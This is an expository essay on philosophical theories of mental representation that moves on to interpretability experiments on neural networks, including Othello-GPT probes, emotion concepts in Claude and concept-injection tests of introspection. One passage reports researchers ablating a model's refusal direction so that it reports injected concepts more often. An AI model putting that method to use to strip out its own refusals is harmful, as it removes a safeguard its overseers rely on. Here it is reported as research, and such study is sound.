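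In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga explains the idea with a toy robot of Shea's. Suppose the robot has to stop at a charging point 10 metres along a track. One component registers its distance from the start, another subtracts that distance from 10, and the motor sets the speed in proportion to the difference. The robot moves quickly at 4 metres, where the difference is 6, more slowly at 8 metres, where it is 2, and stops at 10 metres. It reaches the charging point wherever on the approach it starts.

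Suppose a knock makes the first component read 2 metres too low. The robot will stop at 12 metres, because the component reads 10 only there. The false reading explains both why the robot misses the charging point and by how much. An engineer could describe the same events as changes in voltage, but that description alone wouldn't explain why subtracting one quantity from another normally brings the robot to the charging point.

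The robustness requirement excludes a plant that closes its flowers at dusk if fading light is the only thing that closes them. Such a plant has one input and one response, and nothing in it represents nightfall. If a fall in temperature also closes the flowers, the plant reaches one outcome from two inputs, and the definition leaves open whether two are enough to make a range. According to Artiga, Shea accepts that some processes in plants, and some hormones, probably do represent.

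Artiga's counterexample is a cricket that escapes from bats. About a quarter of its 60 to 70 hearing receptors respond best to high-pitched sounds, including the ultrasound that bats emit. These receptors excite a nerve cell called AN2, whose firing is enough to make the cricket steer away. The route from sound to steering is narrow and largely innate. Yet learning that one of the cricket's nerve cells keeps track of bats seems to help explain how it avoids them. Artiga argues that greater flexibility would let the cricket escape more often, but wouldn't be what made the cell's representational content explanatory.

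Shea offers sufficient conditions and allows that there may be other ways to represent, so the cricket doesn't refute him. Blood pressure is a more troubling case for anyone who finds his conditions too generous. The body keeps it within limits when someone stands up, lies down, loses blood or goes out into the cold, and evolution favoured bodies that do so, which makes this outcome more robust than most in biology. The pressure sensors carry the information that makes this possible, so there is a strong case that they represent on Shea's account.

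### Artiga's defence and Schulte's reply

Artiga rejects the demand for an extra condition. He replies to Burge that one explanation makes another superfluous only if the two are independent. If water is H2O, for instance, explaining a flood in terms of H2O doesn't show that water is irrelevant to it. Similarly, if representing safe water *is* having a certain function, then when we cite the function in an explanation, we have already cited the representation. In that case, Burge's third step doesn't support his fourth. Artiga adds that a representation need not be worth mentioning on every occasion, as long as the notion explains enough in the central cases.

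This reply shows that Burge can't simply assume that functions and representations are different, but it doesn't show that they are the same. Someone who defined representing as being reliably caused could use the same reply to defend the claim that a sunburn has content. In *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, Schulte (2019) holds that the real explanatory challenge is different from the argument Artiga rebuts, and that Artiga leaves this challenge unanswered. One such challenge could be to explain why this particular set of functions should be grouped together as "representation" when so many other selected responses should not.

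Artiga's later paper gives two reasons for attributing content. The first is that it can put varied cases under one description. Ant species recognise their dead by different chemicals and dispose of them differently. Fire ants scatter the corpses around the nest, leaf-cutters put them in special chambers, and other species bury or eat them, but all of them can be said to represent dead nestmates. The second is that attributing content can suggest experiments. Researchers who asked which part of AN2's activity carries the message about bats found that bursts of firing predict the cricket's turns, whereas isolated spikes don't.

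The ants are the weaker example, since one could group them just as well by saying that they all have mechanisms for removing corpses. A critic can also redescribe the cricket experiment as a search for the firing pattern that triggers steering. But researchers also found that the bursts pick out sharp rises in sound and reliably signal where the sound comes from. Calling the firing a trigger leaves out what the cricket can use it to keep track of.

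Artiga also suggests ways to exclude some of the stranger cases. Saliva prepares the gut for food, so a crude theory might count it as representing food. But a signal that food is near is beneficial because of the food, whereas food is beneficial by itself. Oxygen in the blood is also beneficial by itself, so it is not a signal. Vasopressin passes this test, and Artiga accepts that it represents, noting that textbooks already call hormones chemical messengers.

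### A dispute about facts or about a word?

Burge, Schulte and Artiga could agree on what turns a magnetosome, what effects this has and why natural selection preserved it, yet still disagree about whether it represents anything. Their disagreement might then seem to be only about what the word "represent" means.

Ramsey denies that such disputes are merely verbal. A person learning English may call cats "dogs" while knowing what cats are like, which is different from thinking that cats are a kind of dog and expecting them to bark. Ramsey worries that scientists who call a relay a representation will then expect of it what we expect of representations, for example that its falsehood will explain why an animal fails. He imagines a theorist who calls viruses "representations" and defends the label by saying that viruses explain disease, which they do without representing anything.

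This suggests that calling something a representation matters to the extent that it leads us to expect further facts we can check. If a bee represents the scent of chrysanthemum, we may expect it to connect the scent with a remembered place and to stop responding if its flights no longer bring a reward. Saying that a magnetosome represents safe water matters little, because it leads us to expect nothing beyond the function we already knew about. The pressure sensors fall somewhere between. They belong to a system that compares signals and corrects for disturbances, but nothing suggests that their signals play a part in planning or memory.

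Part of the dispute is also about the word "mental", since hormones could represent without belonging to a mind, as doorbells do on Dretske's definition. Shea counts even unconscious, low-level processing as mental if it belongs to an agent's psychology, and he leaves beliefs, desires and conscious states for a separate account. Burge is chiefly concerned with perception, so he thinks a theory that covers hormones has missed what is distinctive about perception. Shea and Burge disagree less than they seem to if Shea is asking what makes a state represent and Burge is asking what makes a creature perceive.

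They still conflict over whether a description of selected functions could ever capture perceiving, and separating the two words doesn't settle that. The extra conditions also don't mark where the mind begins. In the table, the artery's pressure sensors do nearly as well as the toothache, though a person feels only the toothache. Every entry assumes that the state already has a suitable function, except those for the reddened skin and the racing heart, because neither has the function of guiding anything.

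| Event | Constancy mechanism | Separate mechanisms for registering and responding | Guides a robust outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin reddens | Not met: the redness has no function of tracking anything | Not met: nothing in the body uses the redness as a signal | Not met |
| Pancreas releases insulin | Unclear: blood sugar, taste and gut hormones all affect the release | Probably met: exercised muscle can take up sugar without insulin | Met: blood sugar stays steady after very different meals |
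| Pressure sensors fire | Not met by a single nerve ending, but perhaps by a brainstem state that combines signals from neck and chest | Met: the brainstem registers the signal, and the heart and vessels respond | Met: blood pressure stays steady through many disturbances |
| Tooth hurts | Unclear: pressure, heat and chemicals can all cause the pain, but they may not be corrected against each other | Met: the jaw can move without the pain | Met: the person protects the tooth in many different ways |
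| Heart races at a snake | Not met: its many causes have no single danger in common | Not met: the muscles use the blood, not the heart rate as a signal | Not met: the racing helps to bring about escape but doesn't guide it |
| Snake causes a visual state | Met: the person can recognise a snake at different distances and in different lights | Met: the person can also jump for other reasons | Met: the person can avoid the snake from many starting points |

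## Doubts that any such condition can be found

Anyone who argues about whether insulin represents high blood sugar assumes the question has an answer. Stich challenged that assumption in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992). He complained that philosophers had built many theories of content but had hardly asked what such a theory was supposed to do.

### Three ways to test a condition

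A theory of mental representation might try to describe the ordinary concept of a state with content. People easily say that a friend believes it will rain, so they must know, at least tacitly, when such a description fits. If the theory has to spell out that knowledge, people's reluctance to say that a gland represents anything counts against a condition that insulin meets. But the ordinary concept may be mistaken. Stich points to research which found that many people's expectations about how objects move are closer to medieval physics than to Newton's.

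Another task is to find out what beliefs really are. William Lycan, whom Stich quotes, thinks that the word "belief" refers to a natural kind we only dimly understand, much as "water" did before anyone knew its chemistry, and that mature psychology will reveal what that kind is. On this view, whether insulin qualifies depends on whether it shares the hidden nature of the clear cases, and people's reluctance to count it matters little. Stich objects that this makes it too easy for a word to refer to something, since by the same reasoning phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would exist and be oxygen.

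A third task is to set out what a particular science means by "representation". Cummins asks what role representation plays in the explanations of computational psychology, and then what it would have to be to play that role. Insulin would pass such a test if physiologists had to attribute content to it in their explanations. Stich expects different branches of cognitive science to use different notions, so several conditions could be correct without competing with one another.

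Stich also doubts the usual method of proposing a definition and looking for counterexamples. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that people sort things by how closely they resemble a typical example. An emu neither flies nor sings, but people still call it a bird. According to Stich, no ordinary concept that anyone had studied had been found to have a definition that fits all its members and nothing else. This is a good reason not to expect a definition of representation, but a weaker reason to stop testing sufficient conditions. Crickets show that "whatever flies and sings is a bird" is false, and nobody needs a definition of "bird" to see that. In the same way, if a sunburn meets a proposed condition for representation, it can show that the condition is not sufficient.

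Stich thinks merely sufficient conditions are too easy to find. If something is Fodor's latest utterance of "Maria Callas", then it represents Maria Callas, and Stich offers to supply any number of similar conditions. But this condition covers only one utterance, and we accept it only because we already know whom Fodor meant. A useful condition would also apply to states whose content nobody has settled, and would make clear why they have the content they do.

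Fodor thought a great deal depended on the search for such a condition. If everyday psychology collapsed, he wrote, it would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species." Stich replies that nobody can define grooming in terms of physics and biology, yet nobody concludes that primates don't groom. Trained observers agree on when they see it, and he thinks that is enough for science. The comparison works for a friend's belief about rain, but less well for frogs and arteries, because trained observers disagree about those cases. Stich could answer that each science can settle its own usage. A sufficient condition would then still be useful for making one such usage explicit.

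### Content as a theorist's gloss

Frances Egan examines usage in computational neuroscience and concludes that the field's explanations don't need a condition for content. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan 2018) illustrates this with a system that adds. When two groups of neurons in the system fire at 20 and 30 spikes a second, they cause a third group to fire at 50, and other rates combine in the same way. One mapping, the *realization function*, picks out the physical states that matter, here the firing rates. A second, the *interpretation function*, pairs those states with numbers. If every ten spikes a second count as 1, the system has added 2 and 3 to get 5.

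Other interpretations also fit. If 10 spikes stand for 2, and every 10 additional spikes double the number, the same three rates stand for 4, 8 and 32, and the system multiplies. Egan calls such numbers *mathematical contents*. She thinks there is little point in asking whether the neurons really represent them, because the interpretation is meant to describe the system's causal organisation compactly.

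Theorists assign contents such as *edge* or *fly* to internal structures. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early mechanism takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how sharply it changes, which helps to locate edges. For Egan, the theory proper consists of the function computed, the steps and structures that compute it, and what those structures correlate with in the animal's normal surroundings. These already explain why the animal usually locates edges and sometimes fails. Saying that a structure represents an edge adds a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the mechanism with the ability the theorist wanted to explain. The structures are real, but they are correct or mistaken only relative to a gloss.

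In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (January 2026), Egan reduces the view in her 2025 book to three claims: no special relation makes a state represent its object, a state of the same kind could have had different content or none, and people always attribute content for some purpose. In the comments, she applies this to the frog. Someone explaining the frog's place in its habitat may say that its visual state means *fly*, someone explaining how it survives may say *food*, and someone explaining how it catches prey may say *small dark moving thing*.

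Orlandi (2026) replies in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation* that our failure to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on our interests. The same kind of barometer can be used to measure altitude or tyre pressure, but in a given device it measures only one of them. Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had another content, because a realist may deny that two states with different contents are of the same kind.

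Egan and Bergman are closer than they seem, because Egan doesn't allow just any interpretation. A device represents share prices, for example, only if its states follow the market. They disagree about what to say once the facts have narrowed the candidate contents to three. Egan says the theorist's purpose determines which one is the content, but someone could instead say, as Bergman does, that the content is partly indeterminate. So the frog example alone doesn't show that purposes determine content.

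Critics have also asked whether the theory proper can do without content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with, for example, a feature of a stimulus. The neuroscientists provisionally treat that feature as the content, then revise both the content and their idea of which activity carries it. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the feature is one of the facts that help determine content, but is not itself content. This seems right, since a scientist can record a correlation without supposing that the activity ever misrepresents anything.

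Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that even the function computed may depend on content. Consider an electronic gate whose output is high when at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", it computes AND, because the output is low only when both inputs are low. The gate can be connected to sensors so that it moves a mechanical arm when either sensor is pressed, or so that it moves the arm only when both are pressed. Shagrir thinks that which function explains the movement depends on what the voltages represent. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that it depends on causal facts about the voltages. Her reply works for this example, because someone who knows the wiring can predict the arm's movements without knowing what anything represents.

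Egan's account is harder to defend when it is applied to theorists themselves. Their purposes are also about something, and if all content depends on a gloss, theirs does too, which leads again to the regress of interpreters. Egan extends the account to everyday beliefs. According to Orlandi, she compares ascribing a belief with saying that a room is at 20°C, which uses a number to locate a physical property on a scale. But people who use a scale already have thoughts about temperature. Egan could say that causal processes explain what goes on in theorists as well as in frogs. That would stop the regress, but it would not explain what makes a gloss about flies be about flies.

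On this view, Dretske's and Millikan's conditions describe different ways a state can fit the world. They could still help a theorist choose and justify a gloss, but none would determine content on its own.

### Directedness without truth

In a passage from her book that Chirimuuta quotes in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Egan says that neuroscience can show how an organism's activity is directed at things in the world, but that directedness alone doesn't make anything correct or mistaken. Hutto, who took this view of basic emotions, has defended it with the philosopher Erik Myin for basic minds in general. They hold that a frog is directed at flies without representing them, and that only creatures with shared symbols and social norms have states that can be true or false.

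In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) set out the same argument that Hutto made about fear. No matter how reliable the frog's visual signal is or what selection preserved it for, its function may only be to guide the frog's response. Hutto and Myin hold that adding functions to correlations never produces a condition under which something is true.

Mann and Pain find two tests in this argument. A state with content must be able to be true or false, and it must present its object in a particular way. They illustrate the second test with Fred, who reads that Mark Twain has died and hardly cares. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved local man, has died, and Fred is upset. Clemens is Twain, so Fred's two beliefs are true under the same conditions, but they present the man differently.

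They argue that Millikan's theory passes the first test because it doesn't simply add a function to a correlation. Tree rings correspond to a tree's age whether or not anything uses them, whereas a bee's dance *should* correspond to the nectar's location, because dancers and followers evolved to work together. When it doesn't, the dance is false, and that explains why the followers find nothing. A dance can even be true by luck, if a bee misjudges the distance and then makes a second mistake that cancels the first.

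Mann and Pain say that a theory of content doesn't have to pass the second test. Fred has two mental structures for Samuel Clemens, which Millikan calls *unicepts*. The name "Twain" activates one, and the sight of Clemens in the street activates the other. The grocer's news upsets Fred because it activates the second. The difference is in the vehicles, which are the structures themselves, so their contents can be the same.

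This deals well with Fred, but the first test is harder to settle. Hutto and Myin could say that a bad dance sends bees the wrong way without telling them anything false. Mann and Pain ask what else truth would require, and complain that critics such as Burge don't say. They suspect that this part of the dispute may be verbal, since both sides agree about the frog's eyes, tongue and ancestry.

In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh is sympathetic to the idea that content begins with social practices, but doesn't think this rules out content in parts of the brain. Suppose a calculator's numerals have meaning only because people use them for arithmetic. An engineer can still explain the device by saying that one part carries the one. States inside a person who takes part in social practices might likewise have content derived from those practices.

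Hutto and Myin accept that a condition like Millikan's could be sufficient for directedness. But they think a sufficient condition for content would have to refer to a community and its symbols, so no description of a heart or an artery could meet it.

### Content from conscious experience

In an example that Mann and Pain discuss, John Haugeland imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with red and green stripes, though these are generally edible. Haugeland denied that biology could show the whole species to be mistaken. Millikan could say that the birds' signal represents poison, which would make it false for every bird that avoids a striped butterfly, though still true of many yellow ones.

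Angela Mendelovici asks whether a state could be false every time. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, says that a state reliably misrepresents a property for an organism if and only if:

1. the state represents that property;
2. whenever the organism uses the state to attribute the property to something, the attribution is false;
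3. these attributions reliably occur in the same kind of circumstances.

Colour experience in a world without colours would meet all three conditions. This case is a problem for both Dretske's theory and Millikan's.

Her theory does allow some reliable errors. Suppose a state represented a predator that has since died out, and a new predator now triggers it. At first the state is false every time. But fleeing from the new predator is useful, so selection begins to preserve the state for that reason, and in later generations it represents the new predator. Mendelovici argues that errors of this kind are unstable, whereas colour experience could remain useful and false in every generation.

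Artiga agrees that Millikan's theory can't allow for such stable errors, but denies that this is a problem. A defender might say that colour experience represents whatever it has usefully tracked, such as the way surfaces reflect light. But whether tomatoes are as they look seems to be a question about tomatoes and how they look, so a theory of content shouldn't guarantee the answer in advance.

On the phenomenal theory that Mendelovici and Uriah Kriegel defend, content originates in conscious experience, and what an experience represents depends on what it is like to have it. This doesn't guarantee that a reliable experience is accurate. Colour experience is false if things lack the colours they seem to have, even if it is useful. Toothache might also misrepresent reliably. If it presents a throbbing quality in the tooth, and teeth have no such quality, then every toothache is partly false,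 even when the tooth is damaged.

Nobody feels insulin being released or the pressure sensors firing, so on this theory neither has content of the basic kind. Many people would welcome that result, but the theory also denies such content to the brainstem's unfelt record of blood pressure, and to the rough visual signal that makes someone step back from a hose before recognising it. Its defenders can say that these states track things without representing them. Kriegel allows unconscious states a derived content, roughly what an ideal interpreter would ascribe to them. The visual signal could have content of this kind, but the interpreter would need some reason to ascribe it to the signal and not to insulin, and might have to appeal to functions again.

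Critics can also object that the theory does not yet give a naturalistic condition. Being a conscious experience of a certain kind may guarantee that a state represents a snake, but nobody has shown in physical terms what makes a state conscious. Defenders can reply that consciousness needs explaining anyway, and that explaining it would also explain content.

If they are right, a sufficient condition might describe the body's present state. The argument against such conditions depends on the claim that Swampman represents nothing. But if experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman sees and feels as Davidson did, and his experiences have content from the first moment. The condition would have to describe whatever makes his brain conscious, and his racing heart would matter only if it contributed to that.

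## What experiments show about states inside neural networks

Disputes about frogs and Swampman often depend on what an inner state would do in circumstances that nobody can arrange. Artificial neural networks allow more direct tests, because researchers can record and change any internal state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that an experimenter can't set one particular representation in a person and then ask about it.

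A neural network consists of layers of simulated neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, which training has adjusted, adds up the results, and passes on a number computed from the sum, called its *activation*. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that a language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of such numbers, called a *vector*. The model updates each vector at every layer using the surrounding words, then gives a probability for each possible next word.

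Real layers have thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same with three. Suppose the activations average (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) on sentences about snakes and (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) on other sentences. The difference, (0.6, 0, 0.3), is a *direction* associated with snakes. To read a new state, a researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The two averages score 0.6 and 0.15. A state of (0.7, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.57, so it probably comes from a sentence about snakes, while (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) scores 0.21 and probably doesn't. To change the second state, the researcher can add twice the direction to it, which gives (1.5, 0.6, 0.7), and let the network continue.

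### Correlation, use and error

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a given fact from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations correlate with that fact. Damasio's definition uses this same relation, which is not sufficient for representation in a body. It is not sufficient in a network either, because the network may never use the information.

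An *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations, tests whether a network uses the information they carry. For example, a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". A probe can often detect from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. According to Millière and Buckner, when researchers erased this information, language models became worse at making the verb agree with the subject, so the models had been using it.

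A state can carry information and drive behaviour even if it cannot be false, like the spark in Butlin's pistol. To find evidence that a state can be false, researchers need mistakes in the output that a false internal state explains. Suppose a model is given a singular subject and then predicts a plural verb. If a probe classifies the internal state as *plural*, and shifting that state towards *singular* corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from the state and not from a later step. Millière and Buckner regard such evidence as defeasible. It also depends on a theory of content, because calling the state false assumes that its function is to track the subject's number.

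### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a single move can alter many squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model, Othello-GPT, that was trained only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules. The moves it predicted were still nearly always legal. The model might have been keeping track of the board, or it might only have learned statistical patterns in which moves follow which.

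The researchers trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes, which only weigh and add up activations as in the snake example, did poorly. Non-linear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, recovered the board. They then altered the activations so that the internal board differed from the real one, for instance by one flipped disc. The predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board.

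A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed why linear probes had failed. The network encodes each square as *mine*, *yours* or *empty*, relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black, white or empty. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, which gives a linear probe for black opposite patterns on alternate moves. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked, and simple vector arithmetic could control the predicted moves.

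Yuan and Søgaard (2025) showed that the finding doesn't depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards.

It is less clear how closely the internal board resembles a person's understanding of the game. Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local rules, some of them conflicting, which together produce reliable predictions. They also find no evidence that it simulates future moves to plan.

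When researchers edit the network's internal board, it predicts moves for a position that doesn't exist in the game. This looks like a case of error, though the researchers created the mismatch. The network's own illegal moves would be stronger evidence of error if a wrong internal board regularly preceded them and correcting that board made the moves legal.

### When a probe does the work itself

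The success of the non-linear probes left open whether the network represented the board or the probes computed it themselves. The list of moves determines the position, so a powerful enough probe might learn to work out the board from activations that recorded only the moves.

Researchers introduced *control tasks* to check for this kind of problem. They train the same type of probe on the same activations, but with arbitrary labels, such as the result of one coin toss for each word in the vocabulary. The network was not trained on the coin tosses, so a high score on them shows how much the probe can learn by itself. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones, the 95% is weak evidence that the network encodes the real labels. If it scores only 55% on the arbitrary labels, where guessing would give 50%, the 95% is much more likely to reflect information in the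 activations.

The linear probes of 2023 largely remove the suspicion that the probe, rather than the network, works out the Othello board, because a weighted sum is too simple to work through a game. The interventions are further evidence, since altering the board information changed the network's moves, which wouldn't have happened if the network didn't use it. Another way to separate the moves from the board, described in *MetaOthello* (2026), is to train networks on several versions of the rules, so that the same list of moves can lead to different positions.

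A second kind of control checks whether the input alone is enough to explain the result. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied it to an experiment in which a language model learned from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations, which seemed to show that it had access to its own states. They found that probes given only the initial word vectors, before any processing, did at least as well as the model. When they shuffled the data used to define the labels, so that the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

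### Predicting orbits without Newton

A network may also predict well without having learned the structure behind its data. Kepler could describe the paths of the planets before Newton explained them by a law of force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) introduced the *inductive bias probe* to test whether a network has learned such structure. Researchers give a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and observe how it extrapolates. If a network trained on orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics, its force predictions should tend towards Newton's law.

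They did not, even though the network predicted the orbits well. The researchers also applied the test to Othello and to problems about movement on a lattice. Networks that did better on the test were better at learning new tasks that depended on the underlying structure.

This result is consistent with the Othello interventions, because a network can use an internal board to choose the next move and still fail to use it when learning something new. But the result means that neither accurate predictions nor a successful probe is enough to show that a network has learned the laws governing what it predicts.

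### Emotion concepts without a body

Prinz and James hold that an emotion is a feeling of changes in the body, and a language model has no body to feel. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic nevertheless found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation, in its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). These representations vary with the emotional tone of a conversation and influence what the model writes.

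Training may explain why such states exist. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like traits, so the model may develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

A state can represent desperation without being a state of desperation. A novelist can represent a character's despair while feeling cheerful, and a model needs some grasp of despair to continue the novel. The researchers say that Claude has "functional emotions", though they don't claim that it feels anything. For Claude to have functional emotions, the states must have some of the effects that emotions have. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) describes the evidence for this as mixed, because the states alter the output but don't reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation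 as emotions do in animals. It adds that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas the signatures in Claude are consistent and discrete. One might expect this if the states represent emotion concepts without being emotions.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

A person's heart can race without the person feeling it. A state in a neural network can also occur, and even affect the output, without any other state being about it. In experiments from 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to determine whether a model had a state about another of its states by putting a known concept into the model's activity and asking the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a procedure with four main steps.

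1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can insert "thoughts" into its activity, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it.
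4. Count the trial as a success only if the answer is coherent, claims to detect something, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the word.

The last requirement matters because a model could otherwise infer the insertion from its own output. In one trial, Claude denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" in the denial, and only then reported an inserted thought.

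The best models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. None of the models in public use gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an insertion. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. The model usually detected nothing when the vector was too weak, and the concept dominated its answer when the vector was too strong.

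To test whether the vectors simply made Claude say yes, Lindsey inserted them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the share of yes answers didn't rise. Random vectors had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then Claude reported an insertion in only 9 of 100 trials. The explanation in the prompt also made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

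Another experiment comes closer to testing for error. Lindsey forced Claude's reply to be an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. If he had inserted the vector for bread before the forced reply, Claude more often said the word was intended, and sometimes made up a reason. Inserting the vector after the reply didn't have this effect. So Claude's answer depended partly on an earlier internal state, and falsifying that state made the answer false.

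### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations, so they have turned to models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two of the largest such models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) focuses on a smaller one, Gemma3-27B. Its researchers suspected that training Gemma to deny having thoughts was hiding its ability to introspect, so they also removed the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests.

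| Study and model | Reports an insertion | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% or more | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
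| The same model without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald leave out incoherent answers and give the rate at the best layer, and the two Gemma figures come from a weaker insertion than the study's standard one. But in each case the models reported an insertion far more often when there was one.

The models reported an insertion far more often than they correctly named the inserted concept, which suggests that they often detect something unusual without identifying it. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the inserted concept, but Lederman and Mahowald found that they did not. They think the models detect a disturbance and then guess, much as people in some psychological experiments invent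 explanations for their own actions.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models had to pick the earlier inserted concept from nine options. Their choices carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the concept, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect choices. So a model that says "apple" may still hold some information about the inserted concept, though the paper leaves open whether the same mechanism detects the insertion and identifies the concept.

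Gemma seems to detect an inserted concept and name it through largely separate mechanisms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to features just after the point of insertion, which respond to many different disturbances. These features suppress later ones that otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. Before it was trained to act as an assistant, Gemma reported an insertion in roughly 40% of trials whether or not there had been one, so it couldn't tell the difference.

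### Is it introspection or a sense that something is odd?

Some of the yes answers are plainly not introspection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether *another* model had received an inserted thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the best settings, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, though it answered yes more often about its own inserted thoughts. The small open models tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) showed no such difference. In all 40 settings, inserting a concept pushed their answers towards "yes" just as strongly on unrelated questions.

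Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate them, they added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but the researchers left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as insertions. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated text from altered activations.

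*Latent Introspection* replies that a manipulated prompt also changes the internal state, so the models may detect a change but be confused about its source. That seems fair, since a person can feel their heart flutter without knowing whether fear or caffeine is responsible. Singh and colleagues themselves say that the result doesn't show that the models lack introspection.

Their deeper objection is that even perfect detection wouldn't be enough. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be highly reliable, but it need not involve any state that is about another state. This is Mosca's objection to Damasio, applied to a system's record of itself. The Gemma study meets part of the objection because it describes a mechanism more complicated than a single threshold, but such a mechanism may still detect changes without involving a state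 that is about another state.

Inserted concepts are also artificial, so researchers have looked at states that arise by themselves. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described a small set of patterns in Claude called the *J-space*. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the method measures the average effect of each activation on later output, across many contexts, and so picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can then give the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

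The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between the J-space and the human *global workspace*, a proposed brain system that makes information available for report and reasoning. The J-space separates what a model can readily report from what it can't, which is different from separating states that represent something from states that merely occur. The states that keep Claude's grammar correct mostly lie outside the J-space, but they may still represent something, just as the brainstem may represent a person's blood pressure without the person feeling it.

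### Neurons, directions or distances

Researchers also disagree about which physical feature of a network represents a concept. The simplest candidate is the single neuron, but early studies found many neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean *cat*, 1 and 3 *chair*, and 2 and 3 *bread*. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons. But teams that mapped the combinations in the same model got different results.

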